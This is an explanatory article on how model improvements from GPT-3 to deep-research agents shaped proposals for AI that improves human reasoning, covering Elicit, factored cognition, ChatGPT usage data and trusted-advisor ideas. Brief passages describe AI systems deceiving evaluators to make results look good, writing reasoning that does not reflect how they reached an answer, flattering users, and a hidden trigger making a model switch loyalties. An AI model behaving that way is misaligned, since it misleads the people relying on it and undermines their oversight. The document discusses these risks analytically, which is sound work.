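# How language-model capability gains reshaped AI-for-epistemics proposals, 2020 to 2026

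## What AI for epistemics is, and how models changed from 2020 to 2026

AI for epistemics is the effort to get AI systems to give answers that better lead people to the truth, and to build AI tools that improve their users' beliefs and reasoning. "Epistemics" is shorthand for how people work out what is true. The field is young and small. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding projects, told the roughly 40 participants at a hackathon on the subject that perhaps everyone who cared about it was in the room, apart from a few people online.

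One half of AI for epistemics is building tools. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the research-tool company Elicit, gave an example in an October 2025 talk, published as Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*. Someone scrolling through a social network sees a confident claim about a new AI product. A label beside the author's name describes the account as broadly truthful but prone to overhyping AI, based on 300 claims that software found and checked, and the reader can open the details. The other half of the field concerns the answer a chatbot would give if the same reader asked about the claim. Things the chatbot calls 70% likely should happen about seven times in ten, and it should not abandon its estimate as soon as the user pushes back.

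### Why people worried about advanced AI took it up

Most of the people who built the field came to it from concern about catastrophe. In *Project ideas* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued that hardly anyone wants a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) to seize power, so if one does, the most likely reason is that people underestimated the risk. In a second Forethought essay that August, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he called such mistakes "unforced errors" and estimated that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he knew people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. He made the same argument about human extinction in general.

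Finnveden argued for speeding up AI advice rather than waiting for better AI to improve it, because nobody knows whether good advice will arrive before or after the capabilities that make it urgent. He also thought early choices would be hard to reverse. A reputation for reliability takes years to earn, and people agree more readily to trust a method before they know whose side it will favour. Benjamin Todd, a writer on careers and AI, added an entrepreneur's reason in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (May 2024): an organisation that uses AI to improve judgement becomes more useful as AI improves. Both men credit the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea, so their accounts are not independent.

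The argument is strongest where the danger comes from mistaken beliefs, and weaker where it comes from incentives. A better forecast would not stop a company director who already judges the risk correctly but proceeds because a rival would proceed anyway. Finnveden acknowledged that political and self-serving incentives already distort people's beliefs and will not vanish by themselves. Forethought's later proposals partly address the problem of incentives by including tools for negotiating agreements and checking that the parties keep them.

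AI could also make judgement worse. Finnveden's January 2024 essay listed risks including superhuman persuasion and personal assistants that people instruct to shield them from views they dislike. It also raised the possibility that people would no longer need accurate beliefs to have influence once AI made the decisions. Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) distinguished unintended harm from interference by malicious actors. Its central claim is that both good and bad epistemics are self-reinforcing, because people who reason badly are also bad at recognising better ways to reason.

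### Finnveden's two categories of work

In his August 2024 essay, Finnveden divided the field's projects into two categories. One is raising AI's epistemic capabilities faster than its other capabilities. He wanted AI to get better at forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy relative to coding, AI research and biological engineering. He also wanted it to be better at persuading people of true things than of things in general. Measurement belongs in this category too, since a good benchmark gives developers a target. His favoured projects included experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when the answer is hard to verify, and systems that write forecasting questions in bulk, look up what happened and score the forecasts.

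The other category covers projects that help AI's findings spread and be trusted appropriately. Trust can fail when people ignore a sound result or believe a misleading one. Most of the projects are institutional. Finnveden suggested independent evaluators who publish how often popular AI systems state falsehoods or contradict themselves to different audiences. He also suggested laws against paying another company to make its AI speak well of you, and a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to inform policy. He wrote far less about this category, which he said was an accident of how the essay came about and did not reflect the category's importance.

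Finnveden expected much of the work that improved AI's epistemic capabilities in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years. One reason was that methods that build in human knowledge tend to lose to methods that exploit more computing power, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. He also expected companies to invest heavily in some improvements, such as more capable agents, regardless of what people concerned with epistemics did. He therefore advised against hand-crafting fixes for current models' weaknesses and recommended working on problems that industry had little reason to solve.

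People disagree about whether general progress helps with the hard questions. A commenter on Forethought's 2026 article argued that AI already thinks faster and knows more than any person, yet has been surprisingly unhelpful outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. For instance, the commenter could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy assessment of its conclusions. Another reader replied that models were getting better at monitoring their own reasoning. Neither offered measurements, so the exchange settles little. If the commenter is right, though, ordinary AI progress runs against Finnveden's first category and makes work in it more necessary.

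### Five kinds of system

The proposals from 2020 to 2026 rest on five kinds of system. The table puts them in order of date.

| Kind of system | First prominent example | Date | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Attempt a new language task from a few examples typed into the prompt |
| Chat assistant | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | Follow instructions in conversation and answer follow-up questions |
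| Forecasting bot | The system of Halawi and colleagues; entrants in Metaculus's bot-only series | 2024, by August | Give probabilities for future events automatically |
| Reasoning model | o1 (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | Work through a hard problem at length before answering |
| Deep-research agent | Gemini Deep Research (Google), then OpenAI's deep research | 11 December 2024; 2 February 2025 | Search the web over many steps and write a report with citations |

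A **base model** continues text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence, and the model would continue the pattern by translating it. This didn't change the model's parameters, whereas developers had previously retrained a model for each task. Training a base model rewards likely text, which can include common falsehoods. OpenAI also found that human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from articles by people, so models could produce convincing misinformation before there was an assistant that people could sensibly consult.

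A **chat assistant** is a language model with further training in conversation. OpenAI (2022) produced ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which runs as follows:

1. Human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several alternative replies to the same message, and trainers rank them from best to worst.
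3. A second model, the reward model, learns from those rankings to predict which replies people will prefer.
4. The assistant then practises: it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant towards replies that score well. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

The procedure optimises for predicted approval. OpenAI said at launch that during the reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth", and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and the assistant became wordy. The conversational format still let it answer follow-up questions and challenge false premises. The first version had no internet access and declined questions about current topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from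 OpenAI that you can test now*.

A **reasoning model** writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to teach o1 to break problems into steps, notice its own mistakes and try another approach. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for top American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average (9.3% in the post's appendix), and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. Human raters strongly preferred the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. OpenAI withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, which limits how far outsiders can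 use the reasoning to check the answer.

OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, and reasoning models have changed in kind as well as strength. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argued that o1 and its contemporaries stopped improving once they used more computation per task than they had in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that amount. He expected this to be easier to achieve in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a system can recognise small steps forward, than in fields where progress is hard to see. Progress is hard to see on many of the questions that matter for policy or ethics.

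A **deep-research agent** combines this kind of reasoning with web browsing. Google released one first, announced in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). OpenAI followed within eight weeks and described the training in more detail in *Introducing deep research* (2025). The company trained its agent with the same reinforcement-learning methods as o1, but on tasks that required a browser and a programming tool, and the agent learned to plan a search, follow leads and backtrack. A report took 5 to 30 minutes. The agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, against 9.1% for o1. It could browse and run code during the test, so the gap doesn't reflect better reasoning alone. The agent also had weaknesses that are serious in a tool meant to inform beliefs. OpenAI warned that it could invent facts, struggled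 to tell authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

A **forecasting bot** gives probabilities for future events. It usually consists of one or more language models, a search tool and a scaffold, which is the code that splits up the task, calls the tools and combines the outputs. Finnveden's August 2024 essay named the two early examples in the table: *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* by Halawi and colleagues, and a bots-only competition series on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Developers often test such systems on past events from after the model's training data ends, but a news article updated after publication can leak the answer. Halawi and colleagues therefore restricted their system to a small number of websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

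### How to tell whether a capability gain reshaped a proposal

A proposal that follows a new model may owe nothing to it. Three signs point to a real connection.

The most direct evidence that better models changed these proposals is that people in the field say so. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, says that the quality of the underlying models had been the central bottleneck two years earlier and had become much less of one. According to *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, Stuhlmüller told the hackathon that models were only then becoming good and cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or to analyse all news articles. However, this testimony comes from people who want others to join them, and Stuhlmüller also heads a company that builds these tools.

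A limit that later disappears is better evidence if someone wrote it down beforehand. In August 2024, Finnveden's main worry about automatic question-writing was that models "might not quite be good enough", though he thought the next generation might find it much easier. He had a similar worry about setting up forecasting teams inside AI companies. He recorded these doubts before the later models existed, so he could not have fitted them to the outcome.

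A new design may also depend on models having the new ability. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes "ambient superforecasting", in which a person types a question as if into a search engine and receives an estimate as good as that of a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Nobody would build such a product with GPT-3. But writers in this field plan for models that do not exist yet, so an ambitious design may be older than the models it needs. Finnveden's January 2024 list already included AI that would constantly fact-check whatever its user was investigating. When an idea predates the capability, the capability can have changed at most whether and when anyone could build it.

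Factors other than capability may also explain why proposals changed. A public incident can draw attention to a danger even when models have gained no new ability. The effect of mass use is harder to separate from that of capability because better models attract more users, but use and capability do not always rise together. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, but the public did not get a free chat assistant built on it until the end of November. Some of the changes after that date were therefore due to public access and a convenient interface.

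Funding can produce a burst of proposals independently of when models improve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, paid the company FutureSearch to develop forecasting evaluations, and the Future of Life Foundation supported many projects through a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Commercial competition also determines which abilities become products. OpenAI advertised deep research to professionals in finance and science and to people shopping for cars and furniture. Companies had reason to build such an agent whether or not anyone had proposed it as an aid to public judgement. Because competition also drives model improvements, its influence on a proposal can easily be mistaken for the influence of the improvements themselves.

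## Narrow aids for experts in the GPT-3 years

GPT-3 could attempt many language tasks, but its answers were not reliable enough to act on. Early tool-builders therefore gave it small parts of an expert's work and left the judgement to the expert. A well-documented example is Elicit, a program that the non-profit machine-learning laboratory Ought was offering to forecasters by October 2020.

### From forecasting notebook to literature review

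Elicit began as a notebook for judgmental forecasting, which relies on a person's reasoning because there is too little data for a statistical model. A forecaster could split a question into parts, attach notes to each estimate and spread probability over a range of outcomes. Forecasters did nearly all the thinking, while the software worked out what their beliefs implied and kept every version so they could later see which assumption had failed.

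Ought had much larger plans for the notebook, and wrote in the same October 2020 text that Elicit "ends with machines doing most of the work". The software would learn from the reasoning that users recorded, then suggest missing considerations, and eventually propose whole breakdowns of a question for the user to correct. Ought wanted anyone, not only professionals, to be able to ask when a daughter's passport would arrive as easily as they check next week's weather, and it thought many business decisions were implicitly forecasts. It also admitted that nobody had a convincing way to train such a system. Imitating people probably wouldn't take a model far beyond human ability, and reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't provide.

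Ought added GPT-3 to Elicit two months later. In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Ought's Jungwon Byun (posting as jungofthewon, 2020) invited forecasters to teach Elicit "actions" by typing in a few examples, with no programming. Elicit would then apply the action to thousands of publications or datasets. Available actions could find think-tank reports, look up existing forecasting questions or break a vague query into concrete ones.

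This design taught the model by example, so it needed GPT-3. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller describe a test whose prompt gives two definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a third definition without its word. GPT-2, the previous generation, continued with nonsense ("A firestorm later"), while GPT-3 gave the right word, "Catalyst".

By 2022 Ought had turned from forecasters to researchers. About 30% of the researchers signing up had said that literature review was what they most needed help with, according to the April 2022 plan, Ought's *Elicit*. Systematic reviewing also has explicit, published procedures that software can copy. The new workflow joined about ten subtasks. Ought (2022) described how it ran that April:

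1. The user types a question. Elicit removes words such as "the" and retrieves the titles and abstracts of up to 1,000 papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar.
2. A small GPT-3 model ranks the papers by relevance, a second model ranks them again, and the top eight go forward.
3. A larger GPT-3 model writes one sentence on what each abstract implies about the question. If the question calls for a yes or no, another model predicts which answer the abstract supports.
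4. Further models extract details such as the number of participants, the treatment and the dose. A simpler classifier picks out randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance.
5. When the user opens a paper's details, Elicit looks through later papers that cite it for those most likely to criticise its methods.

The result was a table with one row per paper. It covered only the abstracts, and it summarised bad studies the same way as good ones.

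Elicit also misreported abstracts. When Ought prompted GPT-3 with a few examples, the one-sentence summaries were often irrelevant or made claims that the abstract did not support, even though the prompt included the whole abstract. Ought switched to fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task. This made the summaries more relevant but at first increased the unsupported claims, which fell only after a series of better datasets. Stuhlmüller put the remaining misrepresentations at about 10%, which he called "obviously still unacceptable". Ought told users to think of the output as 80–90% accurate and to check each row against the paper. It also renamed the column "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract", because the old name sounded too strong. This error rate is tolerable for a researcher who will open the paper anyway, but much worse for someone who changes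 their medication after reading one sentence.

More than 1,500 people used Elicit each month in early 2022, and over 150 of them used it on more than five days a month. In a February survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if it disappeared. These figures show that some researchers found it useful, but not that they reached better conclusions. Ought acknowledged this and suggested a randomised trial of Elicit's effect on research and reasoning tasks.

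OpenAI's usage restrictions, as well as the models' weaknesses, kept products of this period narrow. When OpenAI's Sam Altman remarked that nobody had built a ChatGPT-like product on the company's models, Stuhlmüller pointed out that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots.

### Factored cognition and the placebo question

The workflow is based on factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. The alternative is end-to-end answering, in which a model receives the material and the question and produces an answer without separate steps that a person can inspect.

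*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) compared approaches of both kinds on whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. A placebo is a dummy treatment. If participants can't tell whether they received it, their expectations are less likely to distort the result.

The most direct approach was to put the paper's text into the prompt and ask about the placebo. This correctly determined whether a placebo was used for 69% of 48 trials and correctly described the placebo for 30% of 20. In Elicit's existing method, a ranking model chose the single most relevant paragraph, and a model from the GPT-3 family answered from that paragraph alone. This method scored 71% and 25%. All 14 trials it misclassified had used a placebo, and each time the ranking model had missed the paragraph with the clearest evidence of this.

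The Ought team then wrote out a longer procedure, modelled on how they answered the question themselves:

1. Find the trial's arms, meaning the groups that received different treatments, and describe each one.
2. Ask whether any arm looks like a placebo group and whether participants could have told which group they were in.
3. Separately, ask of every paragraph whether it indicates a placebo, and combine the answers.
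4. Combine the evidence from the arms with the evidence from the paragraphs.
5. To describe the placebo, rank the paragraphs again and answer from several of the best ones together.

Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and 65% on the description.

The team developed this procedure through the loop that gives the paper its title. A developer starts with a simple breakdown of the task, runs it on papers for which experts have written the correct answers, and finds the step that caused each failure. The developer then splits that step further or rewrites its instructions, and runs the test again. To make failures easier to find, Ought built a free tool that records every call to the language model. The team applied the loop to trial reports and then tried the resulting method on questions about papers in natural language processing.

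| Task | Test items | Elicit's existing method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the trial arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each arm adhere to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

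The gains are large, but several details weaken them as evidence for factored cognition. Records of the placebo runs show that almost all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from asking it about every paragraph. The steps about trial arms, which most resembled expert reasoning, added almost nothing. A crude keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, though only 10% on describing the placebo.

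The adherence result is also less impressive than it looks. Only 56 of the 135 arms had any adherence information in the paper, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right 59% of the time. That is more accurate than Elicit's existing method and within 11 percentage points of the best new one. Part of the improvement on adherence came from showing the model worked examples of good answers rather than from splitting up the task.

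Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of a long document. The result on language-processing papers is the best sign that the method generalises, because the team reused it from the medical trials without redesigning it. Even those questions, however, concerned facts stated in a text.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner comparison, because the right way to split the problem is known. *Factored cognition*, from the open research group EleutherAI, reports GPT-3's accuracy on nested sums. Working in steps was far more accurate than answering directly at every depth, but its accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right in steps and 15% directly. With three levels, it got 17% right in steps and under 2% directly.

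### The argument for supervising the process

Ought had a larger reason for breaking up tasks than better answers about placebos. It wanted to train and check AI systems on their reasoning steps instead of their final results, an approach called process supervision. The argument has three premises:

1. On long-term questions, the outcomes that could train or test a system arrive too late or never.
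2. People can check individual reasoning steps even when they cannot check the final answer.
3. Steps that pass the check combine into a sound answer.

If all three hold, AI can become useful on questions where nobody can score its conclusions. Ought also argued on safety grounds that a system trained on results has an incentive to make them look good, and that a sufficiently capable one might deceive its evaluators to do so. Checking each step would remove much of the opportunity for such deception.

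Ought argued that ordinary training would make AI better at selling than at planning, because a company can collect millions of answers a day about whether a chat persuaded someone to click "buy", but not about whether a plan has bad long-term consequences. The premise that outcome data is scarce is strong for policies whose effects take decades, and weaker for forecasts that come true or fail within months. *Iterated Decomposition* shows that people can improve a reasoning process when they know the right answers, since its developers had those answers throughout and used them to decide which steps to fix. It did not test whether people can do this without the answers, as Ought's argument requires.

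Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of someone with a health question who works through the relevant studies. They check whether each study's participants resembled them, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, and whether it had glaring flaws. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest, or relax the question if none remain. They can easily check whether a study was randomised, but deciding whether a flaw is serious enough to discard the study takes much of the expertise they lacked.

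The written steps must also be the ones that produced the answer. A model can write out plausible reasoning and reach its conclusion by some other route. Stuhlmüller explained that Ought withheld the wider context from each step partly to prevent this. If the final step receives only the earlier steps' outputs, its answer has to depend on them. But a step that lacks the wider context may miss something that matters. Checking steps also takes labour. Reppert and colleagues summarise a comparison by Uesato and colleagues on mathematical word problems, which found that feedback on the process made reasoning steps more correct than feedback on outcomes did, but needed more human labelling.

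Small errors add up when a task is split into steps that must all be right. If each of ten steps is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. When Elicit checked each paragraph for information about a placebo and combined the answers, however, one mistaken answer could be outvoted. Splitting is therefore safest when the parts give overlapping evidence and riskiest in a long chain. Ought planned to build in error correction and sanity checks for this reason.

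Even if every part of a problem were answered perfectly, someone would still have to divide the problem well. In August 2022 an alignment researcher with start-up experience published a deliberately one-sided attack on the assumption that people can do this. He argued that anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people would know how badly humans divide intellectual work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but he expected the two together to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert. An engineer who agreed with him said that ten people designing a complicated device have to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding overlaps, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

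Ought had already tried something similar with people. In a relay, each participant spent a few minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left notes in a shared document for the next person. On one puzzle, players quickly built on one another's notes and found the answer. On another, seven people made progress but didn't finish. A participant gave the critic a bleaker account, saying that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually someone would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. One person who described the experiment considered it not particularly informative, because the problems may have come from the puzzles themselves. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced that Ought had also asked people to judge arguments one step at a time. A commenter, Wei Dai, later found those results inconclusive too.

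Stuhlmüller's reply objected to the form of the attack. He wrote that such rants state a position that is probably somewhat mistaken and leave other people to correct it. He did not answer the point about companies in that reply, but other readers did. They argued that copies of one AI model have no rival careers to protect, and that a good way of dividing the work, once designed, can be reused at any scale. The critic accepted the point about reuse but thought that well-meaning workers would still pass persuasive errors upwards.

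The dispute is about how much context the parts of a problem need to share. The question of whether a trial used a placebo is easy to split into parts, because a reader can usually tell what a paragraph shows about it without seeing much of the rest of the paper. A national policy on AI is harder to split, since changing how it is enforced can change which goals are worth pursuing. Ought's evidence comes from questions like the one about placebos, but the argument for process supervision matters most for problems like AI policy.

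### When one model could do the whole task

In early 2023, Reppert and colleagues wrote that their approach, process supervision, was ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" it on performance unless process supervision got better infrastructure. They also expected models to take over designing the steps.

Reasoning models and deep-research agents have largely taken over that work, so a developer no longer has to specify each stage of a literature search. The new systems lack the safeguard that Ought cared about most. Each step in their written reasoning can draw on everything before it, so it is hard to tell whether a given step mattered to the answer. Better models removed the practical need for hand-built decomposition, but they do not address the argument that nobody can score conclusions about the distant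 future.

Elicit outlasted the method, and by April 2024 it was an independent public benefit corporation (a business with a legal commitment to a public purpose), according to Ought's *Elicit* page. Stuhlmüller still heads it in 2026, and it has since begun automating whole reviews. Under the 2022 roadmap, Elicit would transform "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions" from 2025 onwards, for non-experts as well as researchers. ChatGPT reached the general public first. It would attempt almost any such task but gave users no separate steps to check.

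## AI as most people's main source of advice

A researcher who doubted a row in Elicit's table could open the source paper and usually had the training to judge it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash gets a single answer and probably lacks the medical training to judge it. If that person also takes most other questions to ChatGPT first, across many subjects, and usually acts on the answers, ChatGPT has become their primary advisor.

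People often look first at a search engine, but a traditional one returns a list of pages and leaves them to decide which to believe. A specialist aid such as Elicit covers one kind of work, for users who know enough to catch its mistakes. An authority, such as a doctor who can refuse a prescription or an election official who can reject a ballot, can settle a matter even when nobody asked for its advice. One product can play several of these roles. ChatGPT is close to a search tool for a user who opens and compares its links, but close to a primary advisor for one who reads only the answer.

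A recipe is an easy case. Someone asks an assistant how to cook lentils before consulting any other source, follows its instructions, and knows within an hour whether the answer was any good. If they use the assistant only for cooking, though, it is not their primary advisor.

Whom a person asks first matters more with a medical symptom. Someone with a lingering cough might ask an assistant whether to see a doctor. The doctor still has the authority to examine and prescribe, but the assistant's answer may determine whether the person goes. The patient also learns little from the outcome, because many coughs clear up on their own. Someone who follows bad advice to wait and then recovers will probably conclude that the advice was good.

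Voting fits the definition only if "acts on" includes acting on beliefs that build up over many conversations. An assistant can influence voters who never ask it whom to vote for. Over a year, someone might ask why rents have risen, what a tax change would cost them and whether a minister lied, and then vote based on the beliefs they formed. They wouldn't be acting on any single answer, and they couldn't learn from the election result whether those beliefs were true.

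### How many people ask, and what they ask

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). The figures below come from a list of OpenAI's disclosures in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026).

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
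|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of ChatGPT users more than doubled in the first seven months of 2025. Growth then slowed. In July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach that number.

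*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined what people asked in a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, using one message from each. Software removed personal details and language models sorted the messages, so no researcher read them. The sample covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans and excluded deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI.

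The team classed 49% of messages as Asking, meaning the user wanted information or clarification to inform a decision. In another 40%, the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email, and in the other 11% the user expressed views or feelings. Asking was growing faster than requests to produce something.

The largest topic was practical guidance, at around 29%, according to a summary by Search Engine Journal. Practical guidance is advice adapted to the person. Chatterji and colleagues contrast a training plan that suits one runner's goals and fitness with the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, which are the same for everyone who asks. Factual queries, such as those about qualifying times, rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

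ChatGPT use also shifted toward matters outside work. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages about work more than tripled, but messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to existing users changing their habits, and much less to new kinds of users. This is the best sign in the data that individual users were starting to seek ChatGPT's advice on many subjects.

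Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, though at the volume of June 2025 that comes to about 50 million messages a day. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders had put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but he collected his examples by hand from online posts and articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think this made them unrepresentative.

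### Reliance and accuracy

Usage records don't show how far people rely on ChatGPT's answers, because they leave out whether someone asked it before anyone else, checked its answer or did what it suggested. A person who asks ten questions about a mortgage and then follows a broker's advice adds more Asking messages to the total than someone who asks one question and signs on the strength of the answer. Researchers can ask people about their reliance in surveys, but Chatterji and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own AI use are probably biased. A better study would follow people after the conversation to see which other sources they used and what they decided. It could also randomly vary the answers on a harmless subject to measure how often a different answer led to a different decision.

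Popular advice can also be wrong. In the ChatGPT data, Asking messages scored higher than other messages on a classifier that estimates user satisfaction and in users' own feedback. Satisfaction is a fair test of a recipe but a poor test of a medical answer, because patients who don't know the answer may be as happy with a confident mistake or flattery as with a correct one.

News answers are also hard to grade because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman gave the example of journalists who report one offence after another by members of a particular group. Every report may be true, yet readers come away believing that the group offends more than others. Shulman suggested measuring how an article changes readers' beliefs on questions with unambiguous answers, such as what government statistics show about wheat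 production in Iowa.

Finnveden proposed a similar experiment for chatbots in his August 2024 essay for Forethought. People would talk to an AI about a subject and then answer factual questions on a related one. If they systematically did worse afterwards, the AI might be misleading them. This would catch a slanted selection of facts that checking each sentence would miss. The experiment works only where someone knows the right answer, so it could test an assistant on crime rates but not on whether a war was justified.

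### Proposals for an advisor that many people could trust

By 2024, the proposals went well beyond Elicit's early workflow. Finnveden wanted what he called ambitious epistemic assistance, such as flexible help with policy analysis. He considered a tool that automatically finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments not ambitious enough. Ought had been building something similar two years earlier.

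He set out separate norms for AIs as knowledge-producers and as communicators. An AI is a knowledge-producer when it does original research, the kind Wikipedia would reject because nobody has published it elsewhere, and a communicator when it answers people's questions. It can get a result wrong in its research, or give people a misleading account of a correct one.

For knowledge-producers, Finnveden wanted openness about how the AI reached its results and minimal censorship of those results. He also wanted every political faction to have a technically competent institution it trusts to check the methods. Factions might even train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the AIs reach the same answers.

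For communicators, Finnveden wanted developers to publish the principles that guide what their AI says. Outside evaluators would then test for bias using pairs of questions that differ only in how they bear on something the developer cares about. An assistant would fail if it answered plainly about a rival company's safety record but vaguely about its own developer's. Finnveden also considered a law against systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. He was more wary of a ban on AI falsehoods, because a government could use it to push its own agenda.

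Deep-research agents, which arrived soon after this essay, blur the distinction between producing knowledge and communicating it. An agent that reads fifty sources and draws a conclusion found in none of them does both in the same report, so the reader needs both kinds of safeguard.

Shulman's interview, from July 2024, concerned advice that governments and voters could trust even when they distrust one another. His proposal runs roughly as follows:

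1. Developers train a model to predict facts and events accurately, so that it gains nothing by supporting a political side.
2. They use interpretability techniques, which examine the inner workings of a neural network, to find what the model treats as true, and take its answers from there.
3. Computer scientists on the left and the right, and in different countries, repeat the procedure independently.
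4. If their models agree, people who understand none of the technical work still have a reason to believe the answers. Shulman compares this to scientists of every religion reaching the same conclusions about when dinosaurs lived.
5. Newspapers and watchdogs use the models to check claims, at a cost low enough to cover a billion of them.

Shulman illustrated the benefits with Covid-19. A local official in Wuhan who feared blame for raising the alarm could have pointed to the AI's recommendation. While the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was delaying its own faulty test and blocking everyone else's, an AI that the president trusted could have forecast how the delay would affect his chances of re-election. Governments could have spent many times more on vaccines before the trials ended. Shulman argued that politicians avoided doing so partly because they feared the embarrassment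 of paying for a vaccine that failed, and that public advice from an "HonestGPT" would have given them a justification and made ignoring the advice more embarrassing than following it.

This example benefits from hindsight, since by 2024 Shulman knew which decisions had turned out badly. Following the AI's advice also protects officials from blame just as well when the advice is bad, so they have less reason to question it.

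Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised several objections on behalf of sceptics. One was that some social questions may be unanswerable however intelligent the advisor is. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there is something to know. Wiblin also doubted that the public would trust a source just because it had a good record. Shulman thought much could change even if only leaders trusted it, because they want results and can have allies build or audit their AI. Wiblin then asked what would stop an opposition party from using AI advice to obstruct a policy that helped the government. Shulman answered that many people would find this appalling and that voters could use AI to work out who was to blame. This reply is the weakest of the three because it assumes that the public would trust AI, which Wiblin had just questioned.

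Agreement between rival models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because teams on the left and the right would probably train on much of the same text, and their models could inherit the same errors. Scoring the models on events after their training would expose some of those errors, but only on questions that events can settle.

Shulman thought verification would be hardest early on, when one company or country is far ahead. Those behind could not build a comparable model, and the leader would not want to hand its model over. Even an open inspection might miss a hidden trigger that makes the model switch loyalties. He hoped a weaker but trusted AI could cross-examine the stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

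### Angels-on-the-shoulder

The decisions of individuals are the subject of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which proposes "angels-on-the-shoulder", customised tools that help people make decisions they will still endorse later. There are five:

- An aligned recommender system chooses posts and articles that users still consider worthwhile days later, instead of those that keep them scrolling.
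- A personalised learning system plans a course around the gaps in someone's knowledge and fits it into their day.
- A deep briefing summarises the options, trade-offs and uncertainties before a decision.
- Reflection scaffolding asks questions as a good coach would and lets the user do most of the talking.
- A guardian angel runs in the background and warns people when they are about to do something they may regret.

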